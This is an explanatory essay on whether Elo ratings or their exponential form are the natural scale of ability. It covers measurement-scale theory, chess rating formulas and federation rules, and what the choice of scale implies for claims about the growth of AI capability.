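# Is an Elo-style scale the natural measure of intelligence, and how does the choice of scale change claims about growth?

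## What would it mean for a scale of ability to be the right one?

An Elo rating measures how well someone plays a competitive game. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised the system, and chess officials adopted it. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should collect about 64% of the points in a long series of games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Statisticians use close relatives of the system to place school pupils and test questions on a common scale, and AI researchers use them to rank AI models. People then plot these ratings against time to estimate how fast ability is growing.

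In January 2018, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a chart on its blog of chess programs' Elo ratings from the 1980s onward. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although the computers running the programs became exponentially faster. The computer scientist Ed Felten, who wrote the post, took the chart as evidence against an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an ever-increasing pace. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality.

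In his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (CITP, 2018), Felten accepted the mathematics of the objection. Taking the exponential of every Elo rating gives another scale, which he called ExpElo. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings predicts the same score as the difference between their Elo ratings. Felten estimated that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year. In Elo's formula, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten on the exponential scale, so 50 points a year is annual growth of about a third, or a doubling in a little under two and a half years. Over thirty years, the same progress is a linear gain of 1,500 points on the Elo scale and exponential growth of about 5,600-fold on ExpElo. This conversion isn't specific to chess, since taking exponentials turns any straight line into an exponential curve and taking logarithms turns it back.

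Asking which chart is right means asking for a privileged scale, one with a better claim than its relabellings to show how large a difference really is. Felten thought the Elo rating had that claim, while the objectors preferred its exponential. Another reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players by how good they are, so any numbers for the gaps between them are arbitrary. Measurement theory has names for these positions.

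### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The names come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended about as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that its members were really disagreeing about the word "measurement", which covers several kinds of scale. He classified scales by how much one can change their numbers and still use them for everything they were used for before.

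Suppose a cook has no thermometer and can only tell by touch which of two pans of water is hotter. The cook can number three pans 1, 2 and 3 from coolest to hottest, but 1, 5 and 900 would record the same information. This is an ordinal scale, which means the numbers can be transformed in any way that preserves their order, including by taking logarithms or exponentials. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals, ranked by which mineral scratches which. Stevens put scales of intelligence in the same class, adding that they "try to approximate interval scales".

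On an interval scale such as Celsius, differences carry meaning as well as order. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as warming from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are again equal, at 18 degrees each. An interval scale can be multiplied by a positive constant, which changes the unit, and a constant can be added, which moves the zero. Moving the zero changes the ratios between values. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2.

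The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero. The two objects are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10% higher, and on this scale that percentage is meaningful. Kelvin is a ratio scale, like length or weight, so its values can be converted only by multiplying them by a positive constant, as when changing inches to centimetres.

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a numerical statement as meaningful if every relabelling that the scale permits leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. The statement that today's highest temperature was 1.10 times yesterday's fails this test. It is true for readings of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the readings are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. The ratio between two rises in temperature, however, is the same on both scales. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees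 Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either unit.

The type of scale depends on the measuring procedure as well as the property. The scratch test only ranks materials by hardness, but other methods yield ratio scales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out. So a property that people can only rank today may later be measured in units. Nobody can simply declare a set of scores to be an interval scale, because assuming a scale type means making empirical assumptions about the variable (Narens 1981), and those can be wrong.

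Even for temperature, people can dispute which steps are equal. Early thermometers marked equal intervals of temperature by equal expansions of a fluid. But fluids expand at different rates, and the ratio between those rates is not constant, so steps that are equal on one thermometer are unequal on another. The physicist Ernst Mach held that the question of which fluid expands evenly has no answer until people choose a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that quantities have a structure of their own, which instruments track well or badly. Otherwise, they say, it is hard to explain what scientists mean by measurement error, or why quite different procedures so often agree.

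The right scale of ability is a well-chosen convention on Mach's view, and on the realist view it is the scale that matches a structure ability has whether or not anyone tests it. Felten was looking for the "most natural measure of what we mean by intelligence" on a given task, a phrase that fits either view.

### Odds, log-odds and strength

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A player who wins ten games for every one lost has odds of 10:1, which is a 91% chance of winning. (Draws complicate the sums and can wait.)

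The Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo ratings, gives each player a positive number called a strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Suppose A beats B at odds of 10:1, and B beats C at the same odds. If C has a strength of 1, then B must have 10 and A must have 100. A's chance of beating B is 100/110, or about 91%. For A against C, the model multiplies the two odds and predicts 100:1, a 99% chance that A wins.

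The other scale is the logarithm of strength. The difference between two strengths on this scale is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength multiplied by a constant, with a shifted zero.

| Player | Strength | Logarithm of strength (base 10) | Elo-style rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1,800 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1,400 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The rating rises by 400 from C to B and again from B to A, while strength grows tenfold each time. Equal differences in rating therefore correspond to equal ratios of strength. Readers of a chart with an ordinary axis compare distances, so they see two equal steps if it plots ratings. If it plots strength, the second step looks ten times as tall as the first, because B is 9 units above C and A is 90 above B.

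Actual games can refute the 100:1 prediction. If A beat C at only 30:1, no three strengths could reproduce all three results. Suppes and Zinnes call the requirement that odds multiply in this way the multiplication condition, and they proved that strengths matching every pair's results exist exactly when the condition holds for every three players. When it holds, the units are real in the sense that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent.

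Win records show what type of scale this is only after someone has chosen a rule for interpreting the numbers. If the rule is "divide one strength by the other to get the odds", then strengths of 5, 50 and 500 fit as well as 1, 10 and 100. The only change allowed is multiplying every strength by the same positive number, so strength is a ratio scale. If the rule is "subtract one rating from the other", with the 400-point unit fixed in advance, the only change allowed is adding the same constant to every rating. Suppes and Zinnes call that a difference scale. A rule with an adjustable exponent would allow more changes. For example, strengths of 1, 100 and 10,000 would fit the same games if the rule were to take square roots before dividing. On such a scale, which they call log-interval, even the ratios depend on the exponent.

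Suppes and Zinnes concluded that the choice among these forms "can be based objectively only on considerations of computational convenience", though they saw little point in keeping an extra exponent with no psychological interpretation.

The psychometrician Benjamin Wright goes further in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* (1997). He argues that any interval scale can be turned into a ratio scale by picking an origin and exponentiating, so the distinction has "no mathematical importance", even though it matters for communicating what the numbers mean. This is right only if the unit is fixed too. For example, a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, but after exponentiating, the same rise becomes a factor of about 22,000 on the Celsius scale and about 66 million on the Fahrenheit scale. Log-odds avoid this problem because a one-unit increase always multiplies the odds by the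 same factor.

Changes of unit and zero are routine. Arena, a site that ranks AI models from people's votes between pairs of answers, multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the familiar range of chess ratings. It calls the change "purely cosmetic", and every prediction does stay the same. Exponentiating the coefficients would also preserve the predictions, as long as the rule for calculating predictions from them changed to match. But it would change the relative spacing of the models on a chart, and therefore the shape of a trend.

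### Winning, answering correctly and intelligence

So far the scale has measured winning, but most people who plot these numbers care about something else. In *General capability*, an essay on charts of AI progress, Lewis (2026) separates two steps that such charts treat as one, the step from the measurement to the thing it measures and the step from that thing to what people care about. Lewis objects that existing scales for AI measure something related to capability but plainly not identical with it.

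A living-room thermometer illustrates both steps. The length of the mercury column is the measurement and the temperature is the thing measured, and in a good thermometer equal increases in length mean equal rises in temperature. But the person in the room may care about comfort. Going from 20 to 25 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 35 to 40, but hardly anyone would call it the same loss of comfort, and a more accurate thermometer wouldn't change that.

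The dispute over Elo contains two questions of this sort. The first is whether the numbers measure winning, or answering test questions correctly, on a scale with real units. The three players show what a good answer would look like, and we can check in game records whether actual players behave that way. The second is whether winning, or answering correctly, is proportional to what people mean by intelligence. We can't settle this from game records, because they contain only wins, draws and losses. Someone who defends the Elo scale by pointing to its accurate predictions and someone who objects that a tenfold gain in odds is surely not a tenfold gain in intelligence can both be right, because the defense is about the first question and the objection is about the second.

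The choice of scale changes the comparison even on a school test. A reader of CITP's post imagined two pupils who score 50% and 75% on a mathematics test, and asked whether the higher scorer is 50% smarter, or even 50% better at mathematics. The ratio of their raw scores is 1.5. The ratio of their odds is 3, since 75% correct is odds of 3:1 and 50% is even odds. On an Elo-style scale, they are about 190 points apart and there is no ratio to report. All three comparisons are correct, but none measures how much more mathematics the better pupil knows.

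The gap between a score and an ability can also come from what the test happens to contain. Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems for AI models. If a model's score jumps by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one missing skill on which 60 rather similar problems all depended. Vaintrob is less critical of Elo ratings, whose units come from the activity itself, but grants that they reflect the quantities people care about less directly.

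### What a claim about growth needs from a scale

Claims about progress differ in how much they ask of the numbers underneath.

| Claim | What the scale must supply | Relabellings that can undo the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Today's programs are better than those of ten years ago | Order | None that preserves order |
| This year's gain was larger than last year's | An order among differences | Logarithms, exponentials |
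| Progress is steady, the same amount every year | Equal differences | Logarithms, exponentials |
| Ability grows by 30% a year | Ratios, and so a true zero | The same, and also adding a constant or squaring |

The last row rules out the common mistake of describing rating gains as percentages. A rise from 1,000 to 1,050 looks like 5% growth, but the zero of a rating scale is a convention. If we add 1,000 to everyone's rating, the same improvement becomes 2.5% growth, even though the expected results of games don't change. Percentages therefore make sense for strength but not for ratings. The same is true of doubling times and of "exponential" growth in its usual sense of a constant percentage each year.

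Vaintrob writes that scores need to be proportional to whatever they are meant to measure before anyone interprets the shape of a curve. That is slightly stricter than necessary for slopes and accelerations, where it is enough that equal steps in the score represent equal steps in the ability, wherever the zero lies. Claims about percentages or doublings do need full proportionality.

A claim only about winning needs only a sound scale of winning. Whether a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third each year, which is equivalent to gaining 50 rating points a year, does not depend on anyone's beliefs about intelligence. To say that intelligence is growing exponentially, one also needs those odds to be proportional to intelligence, and intelligence to have a zero. Stevens thought that psychologists could usually do without a zero, because the human attributes they study exist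 in amounts that are large compared with the differences between people. That is reasonable for ranking people or comparing the gaps between them, but a claim that intelligence has doubled requires a definition of zero intelligence.

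## How does a difference in Elo rating become a chance of winning?

A rating system predicts a game by converting the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. The curve used for this conversion is called a link function. Elo derived his from an assumption about how much a player's form varies from game to game, and several chess organisations have since replaced it with a slightly different curve. The choice of curve matters for any argument about scales because the same results produce different rating gaps under different curves.

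### Elo's derivation

Elo started from the fact that nobody plays equally well every day. In his model, a player's performance in each game is a number that measures how well they played. We can't observe this number, only the result, and Elo took a win to mean that the winner's performance was higher. He assumed that a player's performances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around an average that changes slowly. The rating is an estimate of that average.

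Elo assumed that every player's performance varies from game to game with the same standard deviation, 200 points. A player whose true level is 1,800 therefore performs between 1,600 and 2,000 in about two games out of three.

Suppose this player meets someone whose true level is 1,600. The stronger player wins whenever their performance minus the weaker player's is above zero. That difference also follows a normal distribution, with an average of 200. Because both players vary, its standard deviation is larger than either player's. The squares add up to 200² + 200² = 80,000, and the square root of that is about 283. Zero is therefore 200/283, or 0.71, standard deviations below the average, and 76% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the stronger player's expected score is 76%. For any other rating lead D, the calculation is the same with D/283 in place of 200/283.

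Elo borrowed the normal distribution from the theory of measurement error. An astronomer's reading is off by the sum of many small disturbances, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. Elo thought that a chess performance, with its many small judgments and slips, would behave similarly. But he knew that in long series of measurements, large errors turn up more often than they would under a normal distribution, which in chess would mean more upsets.

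### The logistic curve

If the differences between performances follow a distribution with slightly heavier tails than the bell curve, the expected score E of a player with a rating lead of D is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the logistic curve, and the Bradley–Terry model also gives it, since a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The curve can also be derived from the odds alone, without assumptions about daily form. University at Buffalo's *Chess Ratings* (2024), a set of course notes, does this with a contest made up of many small exchanges, like those between a pitcher and a batter in baseball. Suppose player A does well in 75% of exchanges and player B in 60%, and the contest goes on until one does well and the other badly. In any one exchange, A wins with probability 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 and B with probability 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15, so A is twice as likely to win the contest.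 Dividing A's odds of doing well, 3:1, by B's, 1.5:1, also gives 2, and on the rating scale this division becomes a subtraction.

The 400 in the formula makes the logistic and normal curves almost agree at a lead of 200 points. The normal curve gives odds of 3.17:1 at that lead. The logistic curve multiplies the odds by the square root of 10 for every 200 points, which gives 3.16:1. The table also includes a straight line that US Chess, the American federation, uses for newcomers.

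| Rating lead | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 64% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| 400 | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 100% |

For a 400-point rating lead, the normal and logistic curves predict scores that differ by about 12 points in a match of 1,000 games. Chance alone would typically move the score by 8 or 9 points, so telling the curves apart takes many games. The relative difference is much larger for an 800-point lead, where the weaker player should score one point in about 100 games on the logistic curve and one in about 430 on the normal curve.

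### Which curve do federations use?

US Chess uses the logistic formula for players with more than eight rated games, unless they have won every game or lost every game (Glickman and Doan, 2025, *The US Chess Rating system*). Correspondence chess uses it too. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025) first divides ratings by 173.7 so that the formula can use powers of *e* instead of powers of ten, which doesn't change the predictions.

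One reason to switch from the normal curve to the logistic curve was that weaker players win more often than the normal curve predicts. The other was that a computer can evaluate the logistic formula directly, while the normal curve needs a table or a numerical approximation.

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) still uses a table based on Elo's normal curve. Under the regulations in force since March 2024, a 90% score corresponds to a difference of 366 points (FIDE, 2023), while the logistic formula would give 382. An unofficial *FIDE Rating Calculator* lists two later amendments, from October 2025 and January 2026, but they concern top players and faster games, so Elo's table appears to be still in force in 2026. Even people who work closely with FIDE's data tend to describe its curve as logistic, as Milvang (2024) does in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, a study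 of 7.7 million FIDE-rated games.

The difference is negligible in most tournament games, but when the rating gap is very large, it can determine whether the favourite gains any rating points for a win. FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 100% for any lead above 735 points. For players rated below 2650, a separate rule treats a lead of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%.

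Until October 2025 this cap also covered the best players, who could gain 0.8 points by beating even the weakest opponent. According to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, the world number two, Hikaru Nakamura, gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800. FIDE then removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above. In an example from ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster rated 2650 who plays an opponent rated 1900 now gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a defeat. With the logistic formula, the grandmaster's expected score would be 98.7%, and a win would still earn 0.13 points.

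### How results change a rating

After each game or tournament, the system compares the actual score S with the expected score E:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

K determines how much a new result changes a player's rating. FIDE sets it at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400.

Suppose a player rated 1,600 beats one rated 1,800, with K at 20 for both. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points, for a new rating of about 1,615, and the loser drops by the same amount. The lower-rated player would have gained 5.2 points from a draw and lost 4.8 from a defeat. If the ratings are right and there are no draws, the lower-rated player gains 15.2 points 24% of the time and loses 4.8 points 76% of the time, so the average change is zero.

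If the ratings are wrong, the bet is no longer fair. Suppose the lower-rated player really scores 30% against this opponent. At a gap of 200 points, that player gains an average of 1.2 points a game, so the gap tends to shrink until it reaches about 150, where FIDE's table predicts a score of 30%.

Elo pointed out that the update rule works with any reasonable curve. If a federation switched to a different curve, continued play would move the ratings until their differences fitted the new one. So the spacing of players on a rating list depends partly on their results and partly on the curve the federation chose.

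The rule never settles on exact values. Over 30 games against equal opposition, chance alone typically moves a player's measured performance by about 50 points. Elo compared rating a player to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a yardstick tied to a swaying rope. A high K makes ratings follow real improvement quickly but also react more to luck, while a low K makes them less sensitive to both. In *The Sonas Rating Formula*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2002) tested different values of K on games from 1994 to 2001 and found that 24 predicted later results best, when FIDE was using 10 for strong players.

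### What is convention and what could be wrong

The size of a point, like the zero of the scale, is a convention, and FIDE's regulations describe the scale as "an arbitrary one". Players were already used to the 200-point classes of an earlier American system, devised by Kenneth Harkness, so Elo made the standard deviation equal to one class. If he had chosen 100 points, the logistic formula would contain 200 where it now has 400, and every prediction would stay the same.

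The rest of the construction rests on assumptions about chess that game results could refute. It assumes a particular shape for the curve. It also assumes that only the difference in ratings matters, so a player rated 1,200 should score 76% against one rated 1,000, and so should a player rated 2,700 against one rated 2,500. Elo treated all players as equally erratic, a simplification he knew to be doubtful. The formula also doesn't account for who plays White, although White scores roughly 54 to 56% between equal players.

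The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who teaches the University at Buffalo course, writes that as a mathematical Platonist he regards the logistic formula as "divinely ordained". The way odds combine gives the formula a good claim to be the natural starting point, but only for contests in which odds do combine that way.

### Straight lines instead of curves

Until 2020, English chess used a grading system that needed no curve. A win counted as the opponent's grade plus 50, a loss as the opponent's grade minus 50, and a draw as the opponent's grade. A player's new grade was the average of these numbers over a season. Someone who scored 60% against opponents with an average grade of 150 got a new grade of 160. Each grade point therefore corresponded to one percentage point of expected score, however far apart the two players were.

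A straight line from rating difference to chance of winning eventually passes 100%, so these systems need a cap. Without one, a player graded 200 who beat a player graded 140 would score 190 for the game, which would lower the winner's grade. To prevent this, the English system treated any gap of more than 40 points as 40.

With three players, the choice of link function changes the predictions. Suppose A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. On the straight line that US Chess uses for newcomers, both gaps are 200 points, so A is 400 points above C and should win every game. The logistic curve multiplies odds of 3:1 by 3:1 to get 9:1, so it predicts that A will score 90% against C. The normal curve predicts 91%. A match between A and C could show which prediction is closest. Taking the exponential of every rating, by contrast, leaves every prediction unchanged.

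Sonas argued in 2002 that a straight line also fitted results in top-level chess better than Elo's table did. In 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001, players with a 100-point lead scored a little over 61%, compared with 64% in the table. Favourites were therefore losing rating points for normal results, and Sonas estimated that Garry Kasparov lost about 15 points this way during 2000. In the formula he proposed, White's expected score rose by 0.116 percentage points for each rating point, reaching 100% at a lead of 390.

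Sonas changed his mind in *The Elo rating system* (2011), which used 1.54 million games from FIDE's whole pool of players. This time the results followed the curve, which fitted well once he removed the 400-point cap and shrank every rating gap by a sixth. When he kept only games between players rated above 2200, as he had before, he got a straight line again. He concluded that his earlier result came from looking only at strong players, who can't be treated as a separate pool because nearly all of them rose through the lower ratings.

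A straight line can look like a good fit because Elo's curve and the logistic curve are both nearly straight for rating differences between −300 and +300 points, where most games fall. US Chess uses a straight line for players with eight games or fewer. In the formula Glickman and Doan give for them, each point of rating lead adds an eighth of a percentage point to the expected score, up to a lead of 400 points.

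### How a draw counts

The formula predicts points rather than wins. Elo followed tournament practice and counted a draw as half a win and half a loss, so an expected score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. He did not try to predict how often draws would happen.

Draws are much more common among strong players. In Milvang's data, they make up 22% of games where the players' average rating is 1,800, and 40% where it is 2,400. His fitted model shows roughly how this affects a favourite who plays White and is rated 200 points higher.

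| Average rating of the two players | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 68% | 20% | 12% | 78% |
| 2,400 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 76% |

The expected scores are close, so a rating system hardly distinguishes the two cases. But the favourite wins between five and six times as often as they lose at the lower level, and more than eight times as often at the higher level. If a federation ignored draws, as some nineteenth-century matches did, its ratings would put the lower-level pair about 300 points apart and the higher-level pair about 370.

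*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a player with a 400-point lead as ten times more likely to win than the opponent. That is exact only if there are no draws. Because chess games can be drawn, the ten-to-one ratio is between the points the two players are expected to score.

### Why ratings from separate pools don't compare

Games determine only the differences between ratings, and only among players connected by a chain of games. If a club of beginners and a club of masters both start everyone at 1,500 and never play each other, the best player in each could end up at 1,900. Adding 600 points to every master's rating would fit all the results just as well, so nobody can tell how far apart the clubs are until their members play each other.

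Even when two pools share many players, their scales can drift apart. To give a first US rating to someone who already has a FIDE rating, Glickman and Doan use one formula above 2000 and another below it. A FIDE rating of 2,200 becomes 2,264, but a FIDE rating of 1,600 becomes 1,434. Below 2000, a gap of 100 FIDE points becomes a gap of 157 US points. For two players with that gap, the stronger player's expected score is 64% under FIDE's table, but 71% when their ratings are converted to US ratings. The conversion is an average and won't be right for every player, but the two systems clearly don't use the same unit.

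These formulas took effect on 1 March 2024, the day FIDE changed its own scale. Results had stopped matching Elo's table, as Milvang explains, so FIDE moved every rating between 1000 and 2000 two-fifths of the way towards 2000. A player rated 1500 was now rated 1700, and the gap to someone rated 2000 shrank from 500 points to 300. A graph of that player's rating over time will show a jump that doesn't reflect better play.

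Ratings in a pool can also drift without any such intervention. When two players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses, so a child who joins at 1,000 and retires decades later at 1,600 has taken 600 points from other players, many of whom play as well as ever. If enough players do this, everyone else's ratings fall. Elo saw this deflation as the main threat to the meaning of a rating over time, and he advised federations to add points to the pool to offset it. US Chess, for example, awards bonus points for unusually good results. But no formula gives the exact number of points needed, so a rating of 2,000 in one decade may represent a different level of play in another.

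On a chart of chess programs, a program from the 1980s might be 1,500 points below one from thirty years later. That figure usually comes from adding up many smaller gaps between programs of intermediate strength. The older program should score about one point in 5,600 games against the newer one on the logistic curve, but only about one point in 18 million games on Elo's normal curve.

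## Is the rating or its exponential the truer measure of skill?

In his CITP post, Felten granted that Elo and ExpElo predict the same results, but he preferred Elo because it was the customary measure. Arpad Elo proposed his scale long before the debate over AI, and chess officials adopted it. The US federation also sorts players into classes (master, expert, A, B, C and so on), each 200 Elo points wide. Felten asked why anyone should switch to a different measure for machines.

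This history rules out the suspicion that someone picked the Elo scale to make computers' progress look slow. It is weaker evidence about the size of the steps. On ExpElo, every class would be 3.16 times as wide as the one below it. If class C ran from 1 to 3.16, class B would end at 10, class A at 31.6 and the expert class at 100, which would be awkward to print in a rulebook. Officials could have preferred even classes for that reason alone, and Elo fitted his scale to classes that American players already knew. Even spacing on a scale doesn't show that the underlying quantity rises in equal steps. Earthquake magnitudes are evenly spaced too, but each whole step up stands for about 32 times as much energy.

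When Liedes objected that only the order of players is real, Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess" but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. This was a large concession, because chess was his evidence. Error rates also leave the choice of scale open. Suppose one program cuts its errors from 10% to 5% and another from 2% to 1%. The first makes five fewer mistakes per hundred images and the second one fewer, but both have halved their errors. On an Elo-style scale the gains are also nearly equal, at 130 and 122 points. Someone who has to correct the mistakes by hand should count mistakes, but that doesn't mean the first program's ability improved five times as much.

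Liedes was too pessimistic about chess, though. Game records show how heavily one player outscores another, as well as the order of the players. If odds multiply along a chain of players, which we can test against game records, those scores determine the ratios of strengths and the differences between ratings. We can't use them to decide whether to chart ratings or strengths.

### How far ahead is the champion?

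A popular picture of intelligence, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, places a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, far above a chimpanzee. If the picture is right, an AI system that reaches the level of ordinary people might pass the best of them soon afterwards. Some critics reply that in many fields, including chess, the average practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. To check this for chess, we have to compare the gap between a beginner and an average player with the gap between an average player and the world's best.

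Magnus Carlsen's rating is about 2850. A typical chess player might be rated around 1000, and a player who moves at random would probably be rated near 0, though nobody chose the zero to match random play. The lower gap, between the random player and the typical one, is therefore about 1,000 points, and the upper gap, between the typical player and Carlsen, is about 1,850. The table compares the gaps in four ways, all calculated from these ratings with the logistic formula. "Odds" means the ratio between the two players' expected points.

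| Measure of the gap | Typical player over random player | Carlsen over typical player | Upper gap divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 99.7% | 99.998% | 1.003 |
| Difference in rating | 1,000 | 1,850 | 1.85 |
| Odds | 316:1 | 42,170:1 | 133 |
| Difference in strength (random player = 1) | 315 | 13.3 million | 42,000 |

So two people can agree on the result of every game, yet one can say that Carlsen's lead is less than twice the lower gap and the other that it is more than a hundred times as large.

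The ratings are rough guesses. Most people don't play chess, so a "typical human" has no rating until someone decides how much practice to allow. If the typical player is rated 800 instead of 1000, the ratio between the rating gaps rises from 1.85 to about 2.6, and the ratio between the odds from 133 to 1,334.

Other measures would put the best players even further ahead. If we timed how long players need to find a sound new move in a well-known opening, Carlsen would surely be more than a hundred times as fast as a typical player. But any test of what only the best can do will put a huge gap between them and everyone else, in physics as well as chess.

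### Laying gaps end to end

One argument for the rating is that it compares gaps in skill the way we compare lengths. A plank is twice as long as another if two copies of the shorter one, laid end to end, match its length. The same test works for gaps between players. Someone who is better than the typical player, rated 1000, by as much as the typical player is better than the random one is rated 2000. A second step of the same size reaches 3000, which is above Carlsen. Carlsen's lead over the typical player is therefore less than twice the typical player's lead over the random one, so it makes little sense to call it 133 times as large.

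The argument also applies to a single player's progress. Suppose a player gains 50 points by solving puzzles and then another 50 by studying openings. The combined rating gain is twice as large as either gain alone. Each gain multiplies the player's odds by 1.33, and the two together multiply them by 1.78. Anyone who measures improvement by these multipliers therefore has to say that the double improvement is only a third larger than the single one. If each gain were 200 points, the multipliers would be 3.16 and 10, and the double improvement would be more than three times the single one.

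This is a good reason not to use odds ratios as the sizes of gaps, especially on a diagram that places players along a line, but it is not yet a reason to prefer the rating to ExpElo. A defender of ExpElo can measure gaps by subtracting one strength from another, as in the last row of the table, and those distances add up, as they do on any numerical scale. The random player is 315 units below the typical player, who is 13.3 million units below Carlsen, and the sum is the distance from the random player to Carlsen.

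The case for the rating depends on a further premise, that two gaps are equal if the stronger player has the same expected score across each. On the strength scale, two gaps with the same odds have different widths unless they start from the same strength.

The choice of scale can even change which of two skill gaps is larger. Take three players rated 1000, 1200 and 1300. On the rating scale, the gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two. But their strengths are in the ratio 1 : 3.16 : 5.62, so on the strength scale the second gap is slightly larger, at 2.46 units against 2.16.

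The premise is hard to dispute as a rule about winning. The result is the only evidence a chess game gives about the gap between two players, so if two pairs of players produce the same results over thousands of games, those games can't show that one pair is further apart. Someone who still thinks the gaps are unequal needs evidence from outside the games, such as the years of study or the computing power it takes to close them. That may be a good reason to call the gaps unequal, but it concerns something other than winning.

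### The zero of the strength scale

The best argument for strength is that it has a true zero. A player with a strength of zero would lose every game against anyone with a positive strength. Ratios of strength therefore have a definite meaning that we can check against results, unlike ratios of ratings. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Suppose a player scores 50% against one opponent and 20% against a stronger one, or odds of 1:1 and 1:4. After the player's strength doubles, the odds are 2:1 and 1:2, and the scores rise to 67% and 33%. On the rating scale, this doubling adds about 120 points from any starting level.

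Strength can be a ratio scale even though nobody has a strength of exactly zero. Kelvins are a ratio scale, and the third law of thermodynamics rules out cooling anything to absolute zero in a finite number of steps. Zero strength would correspond to a rating of minus infinity, just as absolute zero would on a logarithmic temperature scale.

A more serious difficulty is that a strength of zero means only that a player never wins. A grandmaster who resigned every game on the first move would have a strength of zero but would still know a great deal about chess. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about results, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to say that a program understands chess twice as well as it did three years ago.

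The doubling also depends on what counts as one contest. For example, a match might end as soon as one player leads by two wins, ignoring draws. If the favourite has odds of 2:1 in each game, they have a 4/9 chance of winning the first two games and a 1/9 chance of losing both. Otherwise the players are level again and start over, so the favourite wins the match at odds of 4:1. In general, the match squares the odds of a single game, so a player who doubles their odds in each game quadruples their odds in the match.

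Rating players by matches instead of single games makes little difference to a scale of ratings. Every gap doubles, and a unit twice as large brings the old numbers back. But strengths of 1, 10 and 100 for single games become 1, 100 and 10,000 for matches, and no change of unit turns one list into the other. So one player can be twice as strong as another per game and four times as strong per match. Chess players have an obvious reason to take the single game as the standard, but they have to choose a standard before "twice as strong" means anything.

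### Even errors

Another argument for the rating is statistical. Elo assumed that a beginner's form varies by as many points as a master's. If that is right, and each has played a similar number of games against suitable opponents, their ratings will also be about equally uncertain, say by 100 points either way. On the strength scale, 100 points is a factor of 1.78. A player with an estimated strength of 1 might be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.78, and one with an estimated strength of 100 anywhere from 56 to 178, so the error grows in proportion to the strength. Many physical measurements have errors like this, and statisticians often take logarithms before fitting a line so that the errors are about the same size throughout.

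The choice changes even a simple average. Suppose two players are rated 1,000 and 1,800, with strengths of 1 and 100. Averaging their ratings gives 1,400, which corresponds to a strength of 10, while averaging their strengths gives 50.5, or a rating of about 1,680. Wright recommends taking logarithms before averaging in such cases, and a later note to *S. S. Stevens Revisited* adds that a system of numbers can have both additive and multiplicative properties but can't maintain both at once.

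Having errors of the same size across a scale makes calculation easier, but it doesn't make that scale the true one. If a weighing machine's error is always about 1% of the load, a statistician might analyse the logarithms of its readings, because the errors would then be the same size for a letter and a lorry. But two one-kilogram bags of sugar would still weigh two kilograms together, and a shopkeeper would still charge by weight rather than its logarithm. In chess, the equal size of the errors is itself partly an assumption. If beginners' play varies more than masters', their ratings will also be more uncertain.

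### Could we measure length differently?

If you put two bags of sugar together, their combined weight is the sum of their weights. Chess players don't combine this way. Two players who discuss their moves don't turn into one player with the sum of their ratings, or of their strengths. But philosophers have disputed whether being able to add lengths gives even length one correct scale, so this difference may not show that weight and length have one and skill doesn't.

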